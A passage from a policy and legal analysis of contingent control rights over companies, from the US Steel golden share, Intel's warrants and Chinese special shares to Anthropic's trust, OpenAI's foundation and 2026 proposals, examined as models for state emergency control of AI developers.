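Some of these vetoes have end dates, but the share itself does not.

While Donald Trump is president, the charter requires the company to get the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee", according to company filings quoted by Spotlight PA (2025). Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments must consent. The White House replied that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", which does not match the charter's wording. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) told the company that he holds the share and named William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, as his designee. Kimmitt can therefore veto the listed decisions, according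 to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025).

#### Granite City

The government soon used its leverage. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, where about 800 people worked. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, contacted the chief executive, and on 19 September the company reversed its decision, saying it was "pleased to have found a solution", The Japan Times (2025) reported.

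Accounts differ on whether the government formally used the share. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the intervention as an exercise of the veto. But according to TTNews, the White House said it had acted "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The White House statement is better evidence of what happened, and it suggests that a phone call was enough. US Steel announced plans in December 2025 to restart a blast furnace at the plant, citing customer demand, and was still complying when the *Harvard Law Review* article appeared.

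The veto at Granite City worked like a command because it covered a decision to stop production, so refusing consent meant the plant had to keep running. An AI agreement could instead require the developer to get fresh consent every few months to keep a model in service. Refusing that consent would amount to an order to switch the model off.

#### The legal position

The *Harvard Law Review* article argues that the golden share in US Steel would probably survive a lawsuit. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind CFIUS, bars courts from reviewing a president's finding that an acquisition threatens national security. Courts can review the terms of the resulting agreement, but those terms only have to resolve the threat the executive has identified. But in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court allowed constitutional challenges and held that a company must hear about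 the action, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to respond. US Steel took part in long negotiations and signed the agreement, so it would struggle to claim it had no such chance.

CFIUS has no power over a company that only Americans own and finance. It can review foreign takeovers, as well as some foreign minority investments in companies with sensitive technology. An AI developer that wants money from a foreign sovereign fund may therefore give the US government a chance to acquire rights in it, but the timing depends on when the developer raises money.

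### Intel: a grant exchanged for shares

The Intel deal of August 2025 contains the closest recent American example of a contingent right. The Biden administration had awarded Intel grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip production, but much of the money remained unpaid. On 7 August Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Two weeks later Intel agreed to exchange the unpaid grants for shares, and Tan kept his job.

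Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay $5.7 billion of the CHIPS Act grants early and $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. It would receive up to 433.3 million shares in return, at an average of about $20.47 each. Shares for the Secure Enclave money stay in escrow until the government pays each instalment. If some of that money never arrives, for any reason, the government still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares without paying for them, so Intel carries part of the risk that the government won't pay.

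Intel appears to have calculated the 9.9% stake by dividing 433.3 million shares by the 4.377 billion that existed before the deal. The stake is 9.0% of the enlarged total.

The government has very little say over Intel. A press release from the company describes the stake as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The government must vote all its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would break the agreement, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government or its ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

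#### The foundry warrant

Intel also issued warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can exercise them only if Intel stops owning, directly or indirectly, at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The warrants expire in August 2030, five years after the deal closed. No official has to declare an emergency before the government can exercise them, but the parties could still disagree about what belongs to the foundry business.

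The warrants are meant to make it expensive for Intel to sell control of its factories. Suppose Intel has 4.81 billion shares trading at $40 when it crosses the 51% line. The government pays $4.81 billion and receives 240.5 million new shares. If nothing else changes, each share is then worth:

(4.81 billion × $40 + $4.81 billion) / 5.05 billion ≈ $39.05

Existing shareholders lose about 95 cents a share, or 2.4%, and the government gains about $4.6 billion on the new shares. The loss is noticeable, but a buyer who wanted the foundry badly enough could cover it by paying more. If Intel's shares trade below $20, the government would gain nothing by exercising the warrants, so they impose no penalty. Intel might be most tempted to sell its factories when it is weak, and its share price could then be too low for the warrants to deter a sale.

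Exercising every warrant would raise the government's stake to about 13%, but its promise to vote with the board would cover the new shares too. The trigger therefore transfers money and gives the government almost no additional control. A warrant meant to give a state control of an AI developer would need to cover far more shares, or shares with extra votes, and leave the state free to vote them.

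Intel's 2024 grant agreement had restricted the sale of its foundry business. The 2025 deal released Intel from most of its obligations under that agreement, as far as the law allowed, so the warrants appear to have replaced the restriction with a financial cost to selling. David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said shortly after the deal that he expected the warrants to expire worthless. If they do, they may have deterred a sale, or Intel may never have wanted to sell.

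Intel amended the grant agreement on 27 August 2025 to put the deal into effect (Intel, 2025). The government could not transfer any of its securities for the first year. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell them, but only in offerings spread widely among investors, so it cannot pass its whole stake to one buyer.

Intel warned its shareholders that Congress, the courts or a future administration could decide that some or all of the deal was unauthorised. The Commerce Department can change the terms without Intel's consent if that is needed to comply with new federal laws, and the department's promises do not bind other agencies. Intel also made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, where other governments might object to the US government's stake. An American AI developer with many foreign customers would have the same worry.

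The Defense Department made a similar deal in July 2025, when it agreed to buy $400 million of convertible preferred stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, along with a warrant. The deal would make the department the company's largest shareholder.

### China: a stake in the company with the licence

Chinese internet companies need permits to publish news and distribute video, and the regulators who grant these permits can also order apps off the market. Rules issued in 2017 on online news services provided for "special management shares" in some of these companies. The state usually buys about 1% of a subsidiary and receives rights that such a small stake would not normally carry.

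In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the subsidiary that held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. One of those bodies was a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The new shareholder could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and chose Wu Shugang, an official with a background in propaganda and internet regulation. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that the director had a say in business strategy, mergers, the distribution of profits and senior executives' pay, and that the state could also choose someone to oversee content.

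In January 2023, a similar state-backed company took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba digital media subsidiary, and a new director joined the subsidiary's board. Weibo, a Chinese social network listed in New York, has disclosed the terms of its deal more fully in its annual reports. In 2020 its subsidiary Weimeng sold a 1% stake for 10.7 million yuan, about $1.5 million. The buyer can appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

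The state holds these stakes in the Chinese operating companies, whereas foreign investors own shares in parent companies registered elsewhere. TikTok has said that ByteDance's subsidiary needed the state shareholder for its Chinese licences, and that the shareholder has no role in business outside China. In January 2026 ByteDance put TikTok's American operations into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%, but that deal did not affect the special share in China. A state that copied this approach would need to identify which subsidiary holds what it wants to control. At an AI developer, this might be the company that owns the model weights or operates the data centres.

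Chinese companies do not publish how the state's directors vote, so it is hard to tell whether those directors have ever blocked a decision. The vetoes may also matter less than they seem. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to the Chinese state's influence over companies. Private companies also depend on official favour, and their founders often have close ties to the Communist Party. On this view, a special share helps the state monitor a company that it could already pressure in other ways.

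### Limited protection or political direction

On a favourable reading, these arrangements let the state protect one public interest and otherwise leave the business alone. This reading fits the Intel deal best on paper, because the government promised to support the board, with only a few exceptions. The *Harvard Law Review* article makes a similar case for the US Steel share, noting that earlier CFIUS agreements contained many of the same terms and that the companies consented. It also argues that a golden share can be more flexible than a fixed ban, since the company can ask for permission when its circumstances change.

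That flexibility also worries critics. David McCall, president of the United Steelworkers union, said that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation", Newsio reports. His union had opposed the takeover, yet the intervention at Granite City saved steelworkers' jobs. The case shows how easily a security power can be used for another purpose. Trump's letter states that national security depends on US Steel continuing to operate its various American plants. If so, every proposed closure is a security question, and a president can use the share to protect jobs in a district that matters to him.

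The requirements that European courts set in the golden-share cases help to distinguish the two readings. The US Steel share covers a fairly precise list of decisions, which would count in its favour. But the full national security agreement is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the president has to give reasons, decide by a deadline or meet any test before refusing consent. The Chinese arrangements are more open to political use, because a veto over content lets the state suppress criticism of itself, and a company that objects still needs its licence from the same authorities.

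The formal limits in an agreement restrain only the powers it grants. Trump called for Tan's resignation before the government owned any Intel shares, and the government's promise to vote with the board would not stop him from doing so again. Intel told investors that the government's power over laws and regulations affecting the company could limit Intel's future deals, even though the government would normally vote its shares with the board.

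## Giving a trust or foundation control of the board: Anthropic and OpenAI

A private body can hold a control right in place of the state, as the trustees did at AIG. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and a foundation chooses all of OpenAI's. Both bodies hold these powers permanently, so their record is weak evidence of how fast such a body would act in an emergency. A Dutch foundation provides better evidence, because it held a contingent right and used it.

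### The KPN foundation

The Dutch government held a golden share in KPN, the former state telephone company, until 2005, when it gave the share up during a dispute with the European Commission. KPN still had a private defence, a call option that gave an independent foundation, Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN, the right to demand new shares on fixed terms. The foundation's purpose was to resist influences that might threaten KPN's continuity, independence or identity. Its own board decided when such a threat existed, so the trigger was discretionary, and the foundation itself received the votes attached to the new shares.

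On 9 August 2013 América Móvil, the Mexican telecoms group controlled by Carlos Slim's family, said it intended to bid €2.40 a share for the whole of KPN, of which it already owned almost 30%. The foundation objected that América Móvil had not first agreed with KPN what the takeover would mean for staff, customers and Dutch society. On 29 August it exercised the option, and KPN issued it about 4.26 billion preference shares, slightly fewer than the number of ordinary shares, without having to call a shareholder meeting. The foundation paid one cent a share, a quarter of the face value, or about €43 million in all.

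Each preference share carried one vote, which gave the foundation just under half of the total. América Móvil's share of the votes fell from almost 30% to about 15%. Even if every other ordinary shareholder had sold to América Móvil, it would have held barely more than half.

América Móvil dropped the bid on 16 October. It blamed the foundation, although the two companies had also disagreed about the price. KPN cancelled the preference shares early in 2014, so the foundation held its votes for only a few months.

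The votes were cheap because the preference shares carried almost no claim on KPN's profits. The foundation paid about one cent per vote while América Móvil was offering €2.40 per ordinary share. Unlike a CoCo, an option on such shares can give its holder a large block of votes even when the company's share price is at a record high.

Dutch law helped too. A shareholder who reaches 30% of the votes normally has to bid for the whole company, but a protective foundation is exempt for up to two years once someone has announced a bid. However, in a 2003 case about the property company Rodamco North America, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted this kind of defence only as a proportionate and temporary measure.

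The foundation had an easier task than a state taking over an AI developer would have. It only needed to stop a buyer, and KPN's managers supported it. It never tried to run the company or replace anyone. The Dutch government had no power of its own to block the bid. A law that came into force in October 2020 lets a minister prohibit unwelcome control of telecoms companies.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust before the listing

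Anthropic announced its trust in September 2023. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees, its founding document has to give somebody else the right to enforce it. Anthropic said that the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough, but it did not mention any public official.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither shareholders nor voters can replace a trustee.

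The trust's power over the board grew in stages, from choosing one of five directors to choosing a majority. The last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a page on the partly automated reference site Longterm Wiki, dates the start of that stage to November 2024. But the trust's directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. If the wiki's date is right, the trustees took about 17 months to fill the seats they were entitled to. A state that could appoint directors only after a trigger would need to start looking for candidates before it occurred.

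The trust must also receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), describes these requirements based on the charter in force shortly before the listing. Without advance notice, trustees who are not involved in the business might hear about a decision too late to affect it.

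The notices do not give the trust a veto. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), republished from the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But according to Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be correct if the trustees act through the board. If they objected to the transfer of a model, for example, they could ask the directors they elected to vote against it, and replace any who refused. If the chief executive went ahead anyway, the board would have to dismiss him, because the trustees cannot. Any new directors would be making these decisions in their first days on the board.

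### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of share, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
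| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' portion of this vote. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders could give away 98% of their other shares and keep this voting power. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

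Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. If the founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the Class A vote, so outside investors matter most when the founders disagree. For example, if six founders remain and split three against three, while Class A holders vote 60% in favour of a proposal, the Class F share also casts 60% of its votes in favour, and the proposal passes with 60% overall.

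The founders also held a total of about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September 2026, based on Financial Express's figures for each founder. That is about 10% of the company, since Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5%.

Class N shares carry almost no voting rights, so Amazon and Google can own large stakes without having a say in general shareholder votes. The same is true of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds the 846.8 million shares. Class N shares become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A government that bought Google's stake would gain votes that Google did not have, but those votes would still be part of the 49.9%.

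#### When founders leave

Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing. The founders' control would therefore last at least 540 days, or about 18 months, after the number of eligible founders fell below three. Other events can also end the share, such as the dissolution of the founders' company.

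After that, Class A holders would elect the directors the trust does not choose. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect the majority. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to run it once enough of them have gone.

This control right ends on unusually clear terms, because anyone can count the founders and the days. The long transition also gives shareholders time to prepare. The provision shows that Anthropic's lawyers can write a measurable trigger when the event is simple enough, but no comparable trigger moves votes from one holder to another when a model becomes dangerous.

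### Why an empty seat matters

The trust's majority is narrow. Before the listing, four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board belonged to the trust. The founders Dario and Daniela Amodei held two others, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi to the last. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to loops.

The trust therefore had three directors on a board of six. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote. The trust had lost its majority because one person left, although its legal rights had not changed.

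Trustees can prevent this by keeping a list of people who are ready to serve. The new rules make it harder for them to solve the problem alone, because the board's nominating committee must consent before the seventh director, whom the trust nominates, can join or be removed. Head Topics reports that the founders are expected to control that committee, and The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

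There are several possible results:

- If all seven directors are in place and the seventh agrees with the trust, the trust's side wins by four votes to three.
- If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trust's side loses by the same margin, and the trustees cannot remove that director without the committee's consent.
- If the seventh seat is empty, the board can split three against three. The committee can keep the seat empty by refusing every candidate the trust nominates.

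The summaries that give the trust "four of seven" directors are correct about nominations but overstate its power in a dispute. The trustees can be sure of only three votes, and even those directors must use their own judgment. Requiring the committee's consent could still be defended as a way to find a seventh director whom both sides trust, but an arrangement meant for emergencies also needs to specify what happens if they cannot agree on one.

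### How the trust can be removed

Accounts of how shareholders can remove the trust differ, partly because they cover different dates and documents. Under an older charter, changing the trust without the trustees' consent took 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki. The founders also had another route. In June, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

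The charter that loops examined in October had no clause letting shareholders override the trust. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Loops inferred that any way of removing the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The consent requirement gives the trustees very little protection if someone else can dissolve the trust that owns the share.

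Since the listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This appears to be the current rule, and it explains why Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, similarly told NPR that in a dispute over whether a model was safe to release, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's rights.

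It matters which votes count towards the majority, because if the Class F share counted, seven founders who agreed would already have 50.1% and the second condition would add nothing. Both Mowshowitz and Tallarita think the founders would need the employees' votes, which suggests that the share does not count. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic. NPR puts the employees' holdings at $232 billion, or roughly 15% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing. Together they own about a quarter of the company. They would have a larger fraction of the votes, because Class N does not vote, but perhaps still not a majority. The employees' Class E shares may make up the difference, since they exist to vote on a few protected matters.

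A drafter should therefore check the final charter and the trust agreement to see which classes vote on dissolution, whether "all seven" means all the founders who remain, and whether changing the trust's powers is as hard as ending it. If only the remaining founders count, the trust becomes easier to remove each time a founder leaves.

The new rule protects the trust well against outside investors, who cannot remove it even if they all agree. A single founder can block its removal. The rule gives much less protection in a dispute with united founders, who are also the people most likely to be running the company when the trustees object. Employees would have a financial reason to side with the founders, because a long delay to a new model could reduce the value of their shares. Some might side with the trustees instead, since many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety.

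According to The Standard, Anthropic says in its filing that its provisions for the end of the Class T stock are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the trust disappeared. Flexibility is a reasonable aim for an untried structure. Trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue a mistaken idea of their purpose, which would be dangerous if there were no way to remove the trust.

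### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. Its assets therefore belonged to a charity. Charities have no owners who can sue if the directors misuse the money, so American states make their attorneys general responsible for doing so. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so when it reorganised the business, it needed both states' attorneys general not to oppose it in court.

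Both used this leverage. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI abandoned a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different reorganisation, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

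Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Their main terms on control and safety were:

- The foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
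- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards, and can go as far as halting the release of a model that meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
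- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

On paper, OpenAI's foundation is stronger than Anthropic's trust. It appoints the whole board, so it cannot lose its majority through a single vacancy. OpenAI's directors must also disregard shareholders' profits in safety decisions, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance profits against the public benefit. OpenAI's committee can intervene in a particular release without first changing the board.

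The committee's power is mostly a veto. The attorneys general said it extends as far as halting a release, which leaves unclear whether the committee could order OpenAI to switch off a model already in service. The committee might be able to require safeguards so drastic that OpenAI had to withdraw the model, but an agreement meant for emergencies should not depend on that interpretation.

The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. When the reorganisation took effect, almost all of the foundation's directors were also directors of the company, so they were supposed to supervise decisions they had helped to make. Requiring two foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board gives the foundation more independent advice, but those two cannot outvote the rest of its board. OpenAI told critics of the reorganisation that the nonprofit remained in control and now had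 far more money for its charitable work, but the money does not make the foundation's directors any more independent of the company.

#### What the attorneys general can do

The October 2025 terms are an important precedent because they give state officials defined rights in relation to a frontier AI developer. An attorney general who is notified of a harmful change can object before it happens. If the foundation neglects its charitable purpose, the attorney general can also go to court, where a judge may order the directors to comply or may remove them.

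These rights fall well short of control. An attorney general has no seat on either board and cannot appoint an administrator as the Bank of England can. A lawsuit may take months, and the attorney general has to persuade a judge that the directors broke a duty or an undertaking. Poor judgment about a dangerous model might not be enough. The attorneys general are responsible for charities and consumers in two states, while the federal government would hold most of the information needed to judge a threat to national security.

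The terms may also change. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was making a stock market listing difficult. The attorneys general would then face a choice like the one British ministers faced over Jaguar, when lifting the cap early suited the company's prospective buyers. Anyone using the 2025 terms as a model would need to check them against the current agreements and any prospectus OpenAI publishes.

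No attorney general obtained comparable terms from Anthropic, which was never a charity and so did not have to convert from one. A shareholder can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance the required interests. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to own only $2 million of stock or 2% of the shares, whichever is less. A government could easily buy that much of Anthropic. But directors have wide discretion in how they balance those interests, so the shareholder could challenge a decision but would have little chance of changing it.

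### Whether the people in charge would use their powers

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, and had clear legal authority to do so. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

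The OpenAI case shows that a majority on the board may give directors little power when the staff, the main investor and the chief executive all oppose them. The KPN foundation could succeed by casting votes, but OpenAI's directors needed hundreds of other people to keep working. The directors had also explained their decision badly and had no convincing plan for what came next, so the case does not prove that a well-prepared board would fail in the same way.

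Anthropic's trustees have not had a public confrontation of this kind. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Until then, the trustees can claim to be independent without proving it. They may have influenced decisions in private, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

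Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain what a public benefit corporation can do. Twitter's directors had to take his offer seriously because it was worth so much more than the company, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other interests and refuse. The law would protect Anthropic's directors if they gave up revenue for safety, but it would still be up to them whether to do so.

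#### Expertise

Anthropic says it wants financially disinterested trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five places were filled at the time of the October filing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, chaired the Federal Reserve when it rescued AIG. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

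Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The criticism has some force, because none of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was a trustee until 2024, when he left to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Without someone like him, the trustees may struggle to tell when the company's experts are too optimistic.

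The trustees' main task, though, is to choose directors, and experience of running large institutions helps with that. They can also hire technical advisers. Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs would probably be better than most AI researchers at dealing with a government in a crisis. A reasonable compromise would be to give the fifth place to an expert in AI safety and let the trustees commission their own tests of Anthropic's models.

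#### Unpublished terms

In October, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the trust seems to be a party. The voting agreement could limit whom the trustees may appoint, and if it does, any description of the trust as independent would need a major qualification. The *Wall Street Journal* also called the trust opaque.

The prospectus answered some of these questions, including how the Class F share ends and how the company fills the seventh seat. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans. A company can have good reasons to keep parts of such agreements private, such as security procedures or trustees' personal details, but these reasons hardly apply to the clauses on appointing directors and dissolving the trust. Keeping an amendment clause secret also does less to deter managers from ignoring the trustees,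 because the managers know what it says but outsiders who might support the trustees don't.

### No public trigger and no transfer to the state

Neither company has published a trigger that transfers control when its models become dangerous. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation elect directors whether or not there is an emergency. These standing powers have an advantage over contingent ones, because nobody has to prove that an emergency has begun. The trustees could replace directors over a worrying test result that would never convince a court of an emergency.

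But the same discretion allows Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation to do nothing, because no event obliges them to act. A minister with a contingent right must at least decide whether a stated event has occurred, and Parliament or the press can ask about that decision.

Control also stays in private hands. The attorneys general can supervise OpenAI's foundation and take it to court, but they never acquire its powers. If Anthropic's trustees decided that only the government could contain a model, they could elect directors willing to cooperate with the government, but the published terms do not oblige them to.

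## Drafting a contingent control right over an AI developer

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published terms that would give a government control of the company in an emergency, so a government that wants such control will have to negotiate or legislate for it. American politicians and executives discussed public stakes in AI companies for much of 2026, mostly as a way to share the profits.

### The proposals of 2026

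On 18 June 2026 Senator Sanders released the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders also wants "an equal representation on each company's board", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*.

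The bill's $200 million threshold is a kind of trigger, but it measures a company's size rather than the danger it poses. The bill's computing-power test is worth borrowing, though. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that selling an AI model counts towards the threshold only if the developer trained the model with more than a set amount of computing power, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year as technology changes.

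Leddy describes the tax as 50% of a company's outstanding equity, while Sanders promises the public 50% ownership. Those are different amounts if the company pays in new shares. A company with 100 shares that issues 50 more gives the fund a third of the new total, and it would have to issue 100 to give the fund half. Even with half the votes and half the board seats, the commission could block decisions but not make them, so a tied board would leave a dangerous model running if it were already in service.

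OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that the talks were at a very early stage and aimed to bring in other AI developers on similar terms, and that such a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Sam Altman's earlier suggestions for public equity did not include board seats, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* reports that Altman told Sanders he supported the principle of public ownership but could not accept 50%.

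The administration has shown interest too. Hajdari reports that Trump told reporters a stake would be like "a partnership with the American public", and Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President Vance said Trump supports giving Americans a stake. The Cato Institute estimates that the government already has interests in about 20 companies, counting warrants and golden shares, though *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) calls the figure contested. These interests include Intel's warrants, which have a trigger but would give the government almost no extra control.

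Ownership may even make a government less willing to intervene. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in any decision about limiting the release of an OpenAI model. Schneier and his co-author make the same objection to the Sanders plan and argue that Norway's oil holdings have held back its climate policy. This is a good reason to give the state votes without a claim on profits.

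#### Designs from outside government

Sanders's bill draws on work by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who propose that large AI companies pay a tax in shares that carry limited governance rights. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah thinks this is too weak and wants the state to hold a golden share in each leading developer. Both proposals would give the state its rights from the start.

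Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that the state take shares in exact proportion to a company's existing share classes. It is unclear how that would work at Anthropic for the founders' share and the trust's share, which carry most of the control, because there is only one of each.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He would let governments hold small non-voting stakes or warrants in companies that benefit from public support, with any votes capped or suspended so that ministers cannot interfere with models' outputs. He also suggests keeping safety documentation or essential model infrastructure in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it when a stated event occurs. Escrow would be useful alongside a control right because directors who arrive in an emergency need passwords, technical documents and a list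 of where the model weights are, and hostile staff may be slow to provide them.

An earlier proposal does have a trigger. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford, suggested that AI developers promise to donate part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output (now over $1 trillion a year). A company gives up little by signing such a promise while profits on that scale look unlikely, and that is also the best time to ask for a control right. But the clause would redistribute profits without changing who controls the company, and a model could become dangerous long before its developer's profits reached the threshold.

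### Four ways to write the right

The instruments in the earlier sections suggest four drafts. A developer has to agree to the first three, whereas Congress could impose the fourth.

| | Convertible notes or warrants | Dormant special share | State-named trustees | Statutory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event named in the contract | An event named in the charter | An event named in the trust agreement | Conditions set by Congress |
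| Who finds that it has occurred | Anyone the contract names | Anyone the charter names | Anyone the trust agreement names | A public agency |
| What passes | Ordinary votes | A majority of the board's votes | A majority of the trustees, who elect directors | Direct command of the company |
| Who receives it | The holder | A state agency or its trustee | Trustees bound by the trust's purpose | An administrator |
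| Payment | The loan or exercise price | A price agreed at signing | A price agreed at signing | Compensation afterwards |
| How it ends | The state sells its shares | The share becomes dormant again | The state's trustees leave | A deadline in the statute |

#### Notes and warrants

The conversion formula for CoCos rules out the simplest version of the first draft. Suppose the government buys $10 billion of notes from a developer worth $1 trillion, and the notes convert at the market price. The government's fraction of the votes is:

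10 / (1,000 + 10) ≈ 1%

To get half the votes from the same notes, the government would have to convert them at 1% of the market price, which would give it shares worth about $500 billion for its $10 billion.

The notes could convert into a special class of shares with many more votes. But the control would then come from those shares, which the government could ask for directly without lending anything. Notes and warrants are better suited to penalties, like the one Intel faces if it sells its foundry business.

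#### A dormant special share

In the second draft, the company issues one share to the state now. The share has no votes and no claim on profits until someone certifies that the trigger has occurred. The state then uses the share to elect emergency directors.

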